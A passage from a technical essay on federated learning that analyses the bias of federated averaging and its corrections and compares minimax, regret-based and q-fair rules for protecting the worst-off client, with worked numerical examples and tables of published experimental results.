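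Molly Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, found the exact terms of this trade. Let a_min and a_max be the smallest and largest curvatures, let χ be the largest ratio that the substitute objective may have, and let ζ be the typical size (the root mean square) of the clients' gradients at the true optimum. Then the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee is

ζ (a_max − χ a_min) / (2 a_max a_min √χ),

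provided that the method transforms each client's gradient by the same fixed function of curvature. FedAvg with small enough steps attains this limit. For the two-client example, with ζ = 9.09 and χ = 1.27, the formula gives 3.52. The actual error is 9.09 − 5.60 = 3.49, so the example is close to the worst case, and most sets of clients with the same range of curvatures would fare better.

### Neural networks

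The formulas above describe quadratic losses. Neural networks add another difficulty, which is that averaging their parameters does not average what they do.

Two clients who agree completely can still get a useless model from averaging their parameters, because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units that computes max(0, u₁z) + max(0, u₂z) for an input z outputs the absolute value of z when u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. It does the same when u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1, since the units have only swapped roles. Averaging these two networks gives u₁ = u₂ = 0, so the resulting model outputs zero for every input. Large networks have an enormous number of such equivalent arrangements, which helps to explain why McMahan and colleagues got a good average only from networks with a shared starting point.

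A shared start makes such swaps unlikely, but the averaged model can still fail to minimise the clients' average loss. Suppose a model outputs u·v·z for input z, so that its behaviour depends only on the slope, uv. One client wants a slope of 0 and the other a slope of 4, and each has a loss of half the squared error in the slope. With equal weights, the sum of their losses is lowest at a slope of 2. If both start from the same u = v > 0 and train to their own optimum, one ends at (0, 0) and the other at (2, 2). FedAvg averages these to (1, 1), which has a slope of 1. The first client then has a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of 4.5, although their preferences are equally strong and their weights are equal. The second client does worse because the model encodes the slope as a product of two parameters.

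If the losses are convex, an averaged model's loss for any client is at most the average of the uploaded models' losses for that client. Without convexity, the averaged model can have a much higher loss than any of the uploaded models. A network is almost linear in its parameters over short distances, so averaging is fairly reliable while drift is small and becomes less reliable as drift grows.

### Corrections

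Most proposed corrections repair one source of distortion and leave others in place.

**FedNova**, from Wang, Liu and colleagues, corrects for clients taking unequal numbers of steps. The server divides each client's update by the number of steps that client took, averages the results with the nominal weights, and multiplies by a common number of steps so that training does not slow down. **FedShuffle**, from Horvath and colleagues, adjusts earlier, by giving each client a step size inversely proportional to its amount of data. It also corrects the weights for sampling. **FedProx** adds a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance between a client's copy of the model and the server's, which keeps the two closer together.

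The table shows how they differ in the three-client example. Every client takes part and makes one pass over its data, which takes 60 steps for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. Under FedShuffle, A uses the step size shown, B uses twice that and C six times that. The best x is 1.6.

| Method | Result for η = 0.001 | Result for η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| FedProx with λ = 1 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
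| FedNova | 1.62 | 2.61 |
| FedShuffle | 1.60 | 1.62 |

FedNova is nearly exact for small steps but overcorrects for larger ones. A's later steps are short because its copy is already close to its target, but dividing by 60 counts them as full steps. C's ten steps are all fairly long, so C gains too much. Horvath and colleagues likewise observe that FedNova reduces the weight of whichever client makes the most progress.

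The experiments favour correction, though not always FedNova. Wang, Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs very unevenly among 16 clients, which took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy, FedProx 60.4% and FedNova 66.3%. When Horvath and colleagues trained a model on the lines of Shakespeare's characters, FedNova reached 43.3%, FedAvg 48.6% and FedShuffle 59.6%. The overcorrection may partly explain FedNova's poor result. Making every client take the same number of steps was worse still, at about 36%, which suggests that much of the difference between methods comes from how efficiently they learn rather than from which clients they favour. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, FedNova, FedAvg and FedShuffle were within a point of one another. These figures are overall accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether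 the clients with little data gained.

FedProx also reduces the effect of unequal curvature. In the example with curvatures 1 and 10 and 30 local steps, a penalty of λ = 10 moves the result from 5.60 to 8.46, closer to the optimum of 9.09. But the flat client's copy then covers only 9% of the distance to its own optimum in each round, instead of 79%. FedAvg gets about as close with three or four local steps and no penalty. Charles and Konečný found that, for quadratic losses in general, FedAvg with other settings could match every combination of speed and accuracy that FedProx offered. They suggest that FedProx may be useful as a guard against badly chosen settings. When they trained a neural network on handwritten characters with well-tuned step sizes, the penalty made almost no difference.

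Smaller steps are the simplest remedy for unequal curvature. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, show that for K equal steps the error is approximately

½η(K − 1) · (1/ā) · Σ p_i (a_i − ā) g_i,

where ā is the average curvature and g_i is client i's gradient at the true optimum. (This is the one-dimensional form.) The error vanishes if K = 1 or if all curvatures are equal, and otherwise it shrinks in proportion to η. Reducing η from 0.05 to 0.001 in the two-client example, with 30 steps, moves the result from 5.60 to 8.98. Small steps make each round less productive, so Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, recommend separate step sizes for clients and server: clients take small steps, and the server can then move further in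 the direction of their average update. They also reduce the clients' step size as training proceeds. None of this helps with unequal numbers of steps, where small values of η produce the squared-size weights in full.

Because the error is nearly proportional to η, Mangold and colleagues can also cancel most of it by extrapolation. They run FedAvg with step sizes η and 2η, double the first result and subtract the second. In the two-client example, step sizes of 0.001 and 0.002 give 8.98 and 8.86, so the extrapolated value is 9.10, within 0.01 of the optimum.

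**SCAFFOLD** removes the cause of the drift instead. Each client adds a correction, called a control variate, to every local gradient, and the corrections of all clients sum to zero. Tang and Peng (2026), in *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning*, write the update for equally weighted clients as

new correction = old correction + (client's copy − average of all copies) / (ηK).

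The corrections stop changing only when all copies end the round in the same place. If the model has also stopped moving, each client's corrected gradient must be zero. The corrections cancel when these gradients are summed over the clients, so the average uncorrected gradient is also zero, which is the condition for the true optimum. In the two-client example, the gradients at 9.09 are 9.09 and −9.09, so SCAFFOLD learns corrections of −9.09 and 9.09. Neither copy then drifts, however many steps it takes.

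This requires clients to store their corrections between rounds, which suits hospitals better than phones that may take part only once. It also doubles the communication. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that such methods assume all clients take the same number of steps. In their simulation, a method closely related to SCAFFOLD diverged when the numbers varied at random between rounds.

Noise in the clients' batches also causes error. If the loss is not quadratic, it shifts the model's average position even when all clients have identical objectives. Tang and Peng found that part of this shift is proportional to η² and does not shrink as more clients join. With two local steps, this part is one and a half times as large under SCAFFOLD as under FedAvg, and the ratio approaches five thirds as the number of steps grows. In simulations by Mangold and colleagues, SCAFFOLD corrected the error from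 client differences but not the error from noise, while extrapolation reduced the noise error but only part of the error from client differences. The noise error benefits no client, so it matters more for accuracy than for fairness.

### How much the distortion matters in practice

FedAvg often works well despite all this, and on many realistic datasets SCAFFOLD does no better. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) try to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*. Earlier theory predicted slow convergence when the clients' gradients differ a lot from one another. The paper argues that the right quantity to measure is instead the average drift at the optimum. This is the average of the clients' movements after each takes K steps from the best model, divided by Kη. If it is zero, FedAvg stays at the optimum, however far the individual copies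 move.

They measured the average drift on two tasks, recognising handwritten characters from many people and predicting the next word in posts on the programming site Stack Overflow. They approximated the best model by ordinary training, then let the clients take local steps from it. As the number of steps grew, individual clients drifted further, but the average drift stayed close to zero. They also proved that the average drift tends to zero as the number of clients grows, if every client's data follow the same linear relation between inputs and answers, plus random noise.

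This is good evidence that FedAvg can come close to minimising its stated objective on such tasks, but the conditions were favourable. In the linear model, each input has the same right answer for all clients, and Wang, Das and colleagues say that the clients' contributions should not conflict. People also mostly agree about which letter they are looking at. Every client took the same number of steps in the measurements, so the squared-size effect could not arise.

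In another of their comparisons, at two points during training on the handwriting task, the average squared drift of individual clients was about ten times the square of the average drift. A ratio of that size does not guarantee that FedAvg ends near the optimum, because the two-client example with K = 30 has almost the same ratio at its optimum and FedAvg still misses it by 3.49.

A small average drift does not show that clients agree, either. The average drift is zero for A, B and C if they take equally many steps, although their losses are lowest at 0, 2 and 10. This follows from Mangold and colleagues' formula, in which the error depends on whether the clients who pull in one direction also have more sharply curved losses than those who pull in the other. In linear regression, curvature depends only on the inputs in a client's data, not on the answers. Two groups that have the same inputs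 and disagree about every answer therefore cause no distortion, as long as they take equally many steps. The distortion appears when groups that disagree also have different inputs, as when people in one region use a word differently and also write about different things.

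## What does protecting the worst-off client require, and what does it cost?

Even minimising the data-weighted average exactly would leave client C with a loss of 35.28. Agnostic federated learning drops the fixed weights. Because nobody knows in advance who will use the model, Mohri and colleagues looked for one that does well on every possible mixture of the clients' data, which is equivalent to applying the egalitarian rule.

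### A game over the weights

Write λ_k for client k's share of the mixture. The shares are never negative and sum to one. The aim is to find the model w that minimises

max over λ of Σ λ_k F_k(w).

This is a game between a learner, who chooses the model to make the loss low, and an adversary, who chooses the mixture to make it high. For any given model, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the client with the largest loss, because a weighted average of the clients' losses cannot exceed the largest of them. The learner therefore minimises the largest client loss, max_k F_k(w), which is why the method is called minimax.

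In the three-client example, C has the largest loss when x is below 5, and A does when x is above 5. The rule therefore selects x = 5, where the losses are 12.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 12.5 for C. The data-weighted average loss rises from 4.32 to 10.1. The data counts don't affect the result, and neither would registering C as two clients or adding a thousand clients with the same objective as A. B's target could lie anywhere between 0 and 10 without changing the result.

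The minimax model is also the best model for one particular set of weights, here 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, which give a weighted mean target of 5. With these weights and x = 5, neither the player choosing the model nor the player choosing the weights can gain by changing only their own choice. So the egalitarian rule still uses weights, but derives them from the losses rather than from the data counts.

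A server that knows something about the future mixture can limit which mixtures the adversary may choose. If C will never account for more than 30% of use, the result is x = 3. If the adversary must weight clients by their data shares, the objective is the same as FedAvg's. The next section covers rules in between.

Mohri and colleagues find the equilibrium by moving both players a little at a time.

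1. The learner takes a gradient step on the weighted loss: w ← w − γ_w Σ λ_k ∇F_k(w).
2. The adversary raises each client's weight in proportion to its loss: λ_k ← λ_k + γ_λ F_k(w).
3. The server replaces λ with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one.

Suppose training starts from x = 1.6 and the data weights, with γ_w = 0.1 and γ_λ = 0.01. In the first round x doesn't change, because it is already optimal for those weights, but C's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.33, while A's falls from 0.60 to 0.49 and B's from 0.30 to 0.18. In the second round x moves to 1.81. Later x overshoots 5, A's weight recovers, and x falls again. The algorithm outputs the average of the models from all steps, which evens out these swings. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the averaged model's largest loss approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps.

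### A client that no model can serve well

An example from the same paper shows what the rule can cost. Two clients have equal amounts of data, and every input is the same. Client 1 always sees class 1, while client 2 sees class 0 or class 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin. The model can only choose a probability q for class 0. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred:

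F_1 = −log(1 − q), and F_2 = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q).

Class 0 makes up a quarter of the pooled data, so training on that data gives q = 1/4. Client 2's loss is then 0.837, while client 1's is 0.288. The minimax rule moves q to 1/2, where both losses are 0.693. This lowers client 2's loss by 0.144 but raises client 1's by 0.405.

Client 2's loss cannot fall below 0.693 under any model, because nobody can predict a fair coin. Client 1's loss is therefore higher because of noise in client 2's data. One response is to subtract each client's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss, which gives its regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss.

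In the coin example, client 1's regret equals its loss and client 2's is F_2 − log 2. The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

−log(1 − q) = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q) − log 2.

This simplifies to q/(1 − q) = 1/4, so q = 1/5.

| Rule | q | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Client 1's regret | Client 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1/4 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
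| Minimax loss | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 1/5 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Starting from the pooled model, the two egalitarian rules move in opposite directions, because they disagree about who is worst off. By loss it is client 2, and by regret it is client 1. The utilitarian rule avoids this disagreement, since subtracting a constant from a client's loss doesn't change which model has the lowest weighted sum. An egalitarian server has to decide what counts as a client's utility before it can identify the client to protect. (In the three-client example every client's lowest loss is zero, so both rules give x = 5.)

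Agarwal and Zhang have a similar example with squared error. One source always produces 0.1, the other is a coin that produces 0 or 1, and the model must use either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both means. Minimax loss selects 0.6, although 0.3 is closer to 0.1 and only slightly further from the coin's mean of 0.5. Choosing 0.6 gives a largest regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3.

They also give a case where minimax regret arguably selects the worse model. Suppose the lowest achievable losses are 0 for one client and 0.4 for another. One model gives them losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and a second gives them 0.51 and 0.4. The largest regret is 0.5 under the first model and 0.51 under the second, so minimax regret selects the first. This choice lowers one client's loss by 0.01 but raises the other's by 0.5. Minimax loss selects the second model.

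Measuring regret also requires the server to know each client's lowest achievable loss. According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), Agarwal and Zhang's method estimates this loss by fitting a separate model to each group, which takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. The estimate is also unreliable for a client with little data, because the client's own model can fit its few examples almost perfectly, making its regret look too large.

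*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the subtraction as removing each distribution's intrinsic difficulty. That fits the coin, but a high minimum loss can have other causes. A hospital's records may be noisy because it cannot afford better equipment, or the designer may have chosen a type of model that fits its patients badly. Regret subtracts these disadvantages too. It measures how much a client loses by sharing a model, which is a reasonable basis for a complaint against the other clients, but it is a poor guide to how well the client's patients fare.

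### What the first experiments cost

Mohri and colleagues tested the minimax rule in 2019 on models that are tiny by current standards. One was a logistic regression that predicted from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, with doctorate holders as one group and everyone else as the other. Another predicted the next word in a mixture of film dialogue and written documents. They scored it by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

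| Group | Training examples | Pooled training | Minimax training | Training on the harder group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, accuracy (%) | 413 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| No doctorate, accuracy (%) | 32,148 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 53.1 |
| Documents, perplexity | about 50,000 sentences | 97.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| Conversation, perplexity | about 300,000 sentences | 62.5 | 78.5 | 615.8 |

On the census data, accuracy for the worst-off group, people with doctorates, rises by about two points, while overall accuracy falls from 82.1% to 80.1%. Among 10,000 people in the same proportions as the training data, about 127 have a doctorate, so the model gets two or three more of them right and about 200 fewer of the others. People with doctorates are also a little odd as the group to protect for reasons of justice, since they are worst off only in how well the model predicts their incomes and are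 rarely the worst off in society.

In the language experiment, minimax training brings performance on documents close to that of a model trained only on documents. Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls by 0.12 on documents and rises by 0.23 on conversation.

Protecting the worst group doesn't always lower average accuracy. In a third experiment, on pictures of shirts, pullovers and T-shirts, accuracy on shirts rose from 71.2% to 74.5% and average accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. This can happen because training minimises a loss, and the model with the lowest average loss doesn't necessarily make the fewest errors. However, the results for shirts varied by six to eight percentage points between runs.

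### Small clients and weak guarantees

The adversary can put all its weight on a client with very few examples, and that client's measured loss may be high or low by luck. In Mohri and colleagues' bound on how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss in training, one term grows with the square root of

Σ λ_k² / n_k.

The same sum gave the variance of a merged estimate earlier. Mohri and colleagues multiply it by the total number of examples, n, and call the result the skewness of λ. The skewness is smallest, at 1, when λ equals the data weights, and it is n/n_k when client k has all the weight.

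For A, B and C, the equilibrium weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 have a skewness of 2.9, so the guarantee is about as strong as one based on 34 examples rather than 100. If all the weight moves to C, the skewness is 10 and only C's ten examples count. On the census data, the skewness reaches 79 when all the weight is on people with doctorates, and only their 413 of the 32,561 records count. If the clients are phones, each with at most a few hundred examples, a guarantee that covers every client individually would be almost meaningless.

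Mohri and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the skewness from the adversary's objective, which pulls the weights back towards the data shares. They also suggest protecting groups of clients rather than individual ones. Clients might be grouped by similar data, native language or app. A guarantee for groups extends to each client whose data resemble a mixture of the groups' data, but not to a client unlike the rest of its group. The choice of groups therefore determines which disadvantages the rule can detect.

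### Levelling down

A common objection to egalitarian rules is that they can narrow the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off, without directly helping the worse-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and argues that only someone who values equality above all else, or who expects indirect benefits, could defend it.

Rules that aim at equality itself run the greatest risk of choosing a model that is worse for every client. If one model gives two clients losses of 0.3 and 0.8 and another gives both 0.9, a rule that minimises the difference selects the second, while the minimax rule selects the first. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) penalises the variance of the clients' regrets, which it calls loss gaps, and the server can reduce that variance by increasing the smallest gap. This harm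 is not inevitable, since in the paper's experiments the method evened out the gaps while overall performance stayed comparable to FedAvg's or improved. An adjustable parameter also limits how much performance the server gives up for equality.

The minimax rule permits levelling down but never requires it. Minimizing the largest loss does not by itself protect the other groups' performance when the worst-off group is unaffected, although Mohri and colleagues write that their method leaves that performance alone in such cases. Suppose the three-client model has a second parameter y that matters only to B, whose loss becomes ½(x − 2)² + ½y². At x = 5, any y between −4 and 4 keeps B's loss at or below 12.5, so the rule ranks all these values equally, although y = 0 is better for B and no worse for anyone else. B's weight at the equilibrium is zero, so training does not push y toward 0 either.

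The standard fix in welfare economics is a lexicographic rule. Among the models that minimize the largest loss, the server chooses those that minimize the second-largest loss, then the third-largest, and so on. This gives x = 5 and y = 0. With thousands of clients and noisy losses, the procedure would need many stages and a decision about which losses count as tied. A simpler fix is to give every client a small minimum weight, such as 0.01. Any Pareto improvement then lowers the weighted loss for every mixture available to the adversary, so the chosen model must be Pareto-optimal. This also gives x = 5 and y = 0.

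Neither repair reduces the loss that protecting the worst-off client imposes on others. In the coin example, only q = 1/2 minimises the largest loss, so the lexicographic rule selects it too, and client 1 still has a higher loss because of client 2's noise.

### From a few clients to millions of phones

In Mohri and colleagues' algorithm, every model update requires communication. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2021) combines the game with FedAvg's local training. The server draws clients with probabilities equal to their current weights λ, so badly served clients take part more often. The selected clients each take several local steps, and the server averages the results.

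The adversary should respond to the losses at every local step, but the server receives only the final copies. Deng and colleagues solve this by having the server pick one local step at random in each round and also collect the clients' copies from that step. The server averages these copies into a snapshot and sends it to a second group of clients, drawn with equal probability, who report their losses on it. On average, λ then changes as much as it would if the server had followed every step.

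For convex losses, they prove an error of order T^(−3/8) after T local steps and T^(3/4) rounds of communication, which is order 1/√R in the number of rounds R. Mohri and colleagues' guarantee has the same order in R with one round per step, so the local steps have not been proven to reduce the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy. The newer analysis does extend to non-convex losses.

Large numbers of clients remain a problem. If 10 of 1,000 clients report a loss, the server has to multiply each report by 100 to get an unbiased estimate, which makes the adversary's updates very noisy. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression* (2026) shows that, as a result, the number of rounds in Deng and colleagues' bound for non-convex losses contains a term that grows with the square of the number of clients. When several clients have similar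 losses, noise can also change which of them appears worst off from one round to the next, and *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) notes that training may then oscillate.

*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids much of this by protecting a handful of groups. Each phone computes the model's loss on its examples from each group, trains locally, and uploads the new parameters with the losses and example counts, which add a few numbers per group to the upload. Encryption lets the server see only totals over all phones. The server multiplies each group's weight by exp(γL), where L is the group's average loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

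AgnosticFedAvg was tested on Stack Overflow posts, on characters written by two populations, and in a live experiment with 1.5 million Spanish-language phone keyboards.

| Group | FedAvg | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, perplexity | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| Questions, perplexity | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| High-school students' writing, accuracy (%) | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| Census workers' writing, accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 84.9 |
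| Spanish in Argentina, perplexity | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| Spanish in other Latin American countries, perplexity | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| Spanish in the United States, perplexity | 44.2 | 52.2 |

Protecting the worst-off client requires little sacrifice for handwriting, where the lowest accuracy rises by 2.3 points and the census workers' accuracy falls by 1.4. On Stack Overflow, the sacrifice is very large relative to the gain. Questions become the worse-served group, so the highest perplexity falls only from 53.1 to 52.7. The loss on questions rises by 0.19, while the largest loss falls by less than 0.01. Answers had been the harder group even though they made up more than half of the training data, so a shortage of data does not explain their disadvantage.

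The keyboard experiment failed by the method's own criterion. Ro and colleagues count it as a success because Argentina, the worst-served group under FedAvg, gained, but the highest perplexity of any group rose from 56.0 in Argentina to 60.6 in other Latin American countries. A true minimax model cannot have a larger worst loss than FedAvg's model, at least on the training data, so the algorithm did not find one. The model it produced performs much like one trained on Argentine phones alone, which scored 55.0, 62.2 and 52.8 on the three groups. Perhaps the adversary gave Argentina too much weight and did not correct it in time. A later section has another benchmark in which minimax training does not reach the best result for the worst-served client.

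Argentina may not have needed protection. Under FedAvg, it had the worst perplexity but the best accuracy. The model predicted 11.9% of words correctly there, compared with 11.3% in the other Latin American countries and 10.5% in the United States. Measured by accuracy, users in the United States were the worst off, and AgnosticFedAvg lowered their accuracy to 9.6%.

### Local steps in a minimax game

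Under FedAvg, clients that take more local steps gain effective weight. Sharma, Panda and Joshi (2023), in *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity*, prove that this also happens in minimax training when clients locally update both the model and the adversary's variables. In agnostic federated learning, a client that takes τ_k such steps raises its own weight τ_k times per round, so training minimises the largest τ_k F_k instead of the largest loss. If A, B and C take 60, 30 and 10 small steps, the result is x = 2.90 instead of 5, with a loss of 4.2 for A and 25.2 for C. Sharma and colleagues correct this as FedNova does.

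In this example, setting the weights from the clients' losses on the shared model corrects the problem. A's extra steps pull the model to the left at first. C's loss then exceeds A's, and the adversary raises C's weight until the two losses are equal again. The weights settle at 1/7 for A and 6/7 for C, and x returns to 5.

However, the adversary can only change the clients' weights, and client drift can cause harm that reweighting cannot fix. In the earlier example with two parameters and unequal curvatures, FedAvg with 30 local steps gave each of two clients a loss of 112.4, more than twice the 45.5 that another model would have given each of them. Because the two losses are equal, changing the weights would not raise the weighted average loss, so minimax training can stay at the worse model.

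Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, show that this is a general problem. With more than one local step per round and a fixed step size, training usually stops at a point other than the minimax solution, even if all clients take equally many steps and compute exact gradients. Their correction resembles SCAFFOLD's, but the clients recompute it every round from their gradients at the shared model, which requires an extra exchange with the server. The proof of fast convergence assumes that the objective curves in the adversary's variables, but Σ λ_k F_k is linear in λ. A penalty on skewness would supply the curvature.

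### Doubt about each client's own data

All these methods assume that a client's examples accurately represent its needs. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second adversary that can alter each client's data. It can replace any example with a worse one, subject to a penalty of ρ_k times the squared distance between the two. The server then minimises the largest of these worst-case losses. A low ρ_k allows larger changes and so reflects more doubt about client k's data.

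Liu and colleagues simulated six markets in which a shared model predicts demand. The largest client had 600 training records and the smallest had 25. In deployment the proportions were reversed, with the smallest client accounting for 60% of cases, and most clients' data had also shifted. When all clients took part in every training round, the average squared error in deployment was 0.0352 for FedAvg, 0.0148 for both agnostic federated learning and Deng and colleagues' method, and 0.0136 for Liu and colleagues' new method. Most of the improvement thus comes from guarding against a change in the mixture of clients, and the new method's further gain is smaller than the variation between runs. When the mixture did not change, FedAvg had the lowest error. Liu and colleagues report averages over the deployment mixture rather than the worst client's error, so their results support minimax training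 more as a safeguard against an unknown mixture than as protection for the worst-off client.

The method also treats small clients differently from Mohri and colleagues' skewness penalty, which moves weight from small clients to large ones because small samples are unreliable. Liu and colleagues set ρ_k at 9.6 for the client with 600 records and 5.6 for the one with 25. The extra uncertainty about the small client's data inflates its loss more for the same model, and the adversary gives more weight to clients with larger losses.

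## What lies between the average and the worst case?

In the three-client example, the data-weighted average selects x = 1.6 and the minimax rule selects x = 5. A server can choose a value in between by increasing each client's weight as its loss grows, without giving all the weight to the client with the largest loss.

The average loss is lowest at x = 1.6, so a small move from there toward C's optimum barely raises it, while C's loss falls quickly. Moving from 1.6 to 2 raises the average loss by 0.08 and lowers C's loss by 3.28. Moving the same distance from 4.6 to 5 raises the average loss by 1.28 and lowers C's loss by only 2.08.

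### Weights that follow the losses

Suppose the server minimises Σ p_i φ(F_i(w)), where φ is an increasing function. Zhang and colleagues show that many fair methods have this form and differ only in φ. It amounts to minimising a generalised mean of the losses, φ⁻¹(Σ p_i φ(F_i)), because applying φ⁻¹ doesn't change which model comes out lowest. By the chain rule, the gradient is

Σ p_i φ′(F_i) ∇F_i.

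The gradient of FedAvg's objective is Σ p_i ∇F_i, so client i has weight p_i. Applying a function φ to each client's loss changes only these weights. Client i's weight becomes proportional to p_i φ′(F_i), which grows with the client's loss if φ curves upwards.

Li and colleagues raised each loss to a power and called the result q-fair federated learning (q-FFL). The same four researchers later used an exponential instead in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (TERM; Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020). The exponential has a long history in statistics and information theory, according to *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021).

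| Rule | φ(F) | Client i's weight, up to a common factor |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | F | p_i |
| q-FFL | F^(q+1)/(q+1) | p_i F_i^q |
| TERM with tilt α | exp(αF) | p_i exp(αF_i) |
| Nash rule | −log(M − F) | p_i/(M − F_i) |
| Minimax | limit as q or α grows | all on the largest loss |

Here is what these rules do to A, B and C.

| Rule | x | Weights of A, B, C | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Data-weighted average |
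|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.6 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 35.28 | 4.32 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 3.52 | 0.60, 0.06, 0.34 | 6.19 | 1.15 | 21.00 | 6.16 |
| TERM, α = 0.1 | 3.64 | 0.51, 0.15, 0.33 | 6.63 | 1.35 | 20.22 | 6.40 |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 4.59 | 0.54, 0.00, 0.46 | 10.55 | 3.36 | 14.62 | 8.80 |
| Minimax | 5 | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 | 12.50 | 4.50 | 12.50 | 10.10 |

If training with q = 1 starts from x = 1.6, C's weight is 0.82 at first. As x increases, C's loss and weight both fall, until x reaches 3.52, where it equals the weighted mean of the targets. A FedAvg server with fixed weights of 0.60, 0.06 and 0.34 would end at the same model. Fair training of this kind is therefore FedAvg with weights that rise and fall with the clients' losses.

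q-FFL's power and TERM's exponential lead to similar models here but treat B differently. q-FFL gives almost no weight to a client with almost no loss, while TERM gives it a larger share. They also respond differently to how losses are measured. Multiplying every loss by ten doesn't change q-FFL's choice of model but makes a given tilt in TERM ten times as strong. Adding the same positive constant to every loss has no effect on TERM but makes q-FFL's weights more equal, because it brings the ratios between losses closer to one.

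Both rules can also be written as a restrained version of the minimax game. Zhang and colleagues show that TERM lets the adversary choose any mixture λ of the clients but charges it

(1/α) Σ λ_i log(λ_i/p_i),

which is zero at the data weights and grows as λ moves away from them. This resembles Mohri and colleagues' penalty on skewness. In the example, the adversary's best mixture at x = 3.64 raises the weighted loss from 6.40 to about 10.4, at a charge of 2.2. Under q-FFL there is no charge, but the adversary has to stay within a limited region around the data weights, which expands as q grows. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, Li, Beirami and colleagues prove that raising the tilt never raises the largest loss and never lowers the average.

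### Why the step size has to adapt

Raising a loss to a power also changes its curvature, and a safe step size is roughly the inverse of the curvature. If F has curvature at most L, Li and colleagues show that F^(q+1)/(q+1) has curvature at most

L F^q + q F^(q−1) ‖∇F‖²

at the current model. For client C at x = 1.6, this is 106 for q = 1 and about 600 million for q = 5. At x = 4.59 the second figure has dropped to 7 million. No fixed step size works for every q, or even for the whole of one run. With q = 5, an ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 from x = 1.6 would send x to about 4.6 million.

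Their algorithm, q-FedAvg, calculates the step from the losses instead.

1. The server draws clients with probabilities p_i and sends them the current model w.
2. Each client computes its loss F_i on w, trains locally with step size η, and ends at w_i.
3. The client uses Δ_i = (w − w_i)/η in place of its gradient. It uploads F_i^q Δ_i and the number h_i = q F_i^(q−1) ‖Δ_i‖² + F_i^q/η.
4. The server sums both quantities over the clients and moves to w − Σ F_i^q Δ_i / Σ h_i.

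With q = 0, step 4 gives the plain average of the copies, as in FedAvg. If A, B and C each take one local step with η = 0.1 from x = 1.6, and the sums weight them by their data, the model moves to 2.15 for q = 1 and to 2.02 for q = 5. An engineer can tune η once, at q = 0, and reuse it for every other q.

Using Δ_i in place of the gradient is a heuristic that is exact only for a single full step, so client drift can distort this objective too. Li and colleagues found that q-FedAvg converged more slowly on their synthetic data than a version without local training, and they suspect that drift was the cause.

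### What q-FFL achieved in experiments

The main results, from 2019, use the four datasets described earlier. The table gives test accuracy in percent and repeats the earlier figures for equal weighting.

| Dataset | q | Average, FedAvg | Average, q-FFL | Worst-10%, FedAvg | Worst-10%, equal weights | Worst-10%, q-FFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 | 79.0 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 31.1 |
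| Vehicle | 5 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 43.0 | 45.4 | 69.9 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 15.9 | 21.1 | 23.0 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 41.0 | 42.1 |

On the vehicle data, q-FFL raises accuracy by 27 points for the worst-served sensors and lowers it by less than two for the best-served, while the average holds steady. Equal weighting could do little here because the sensors have similar amounts of data, so helping the worst-served ones takes a rule that responds to losses. On the other three datasets, equal weighting alone achieves most of the gain, and on the synthetic data it also has a higher average than q-FFL, at 82.2%.

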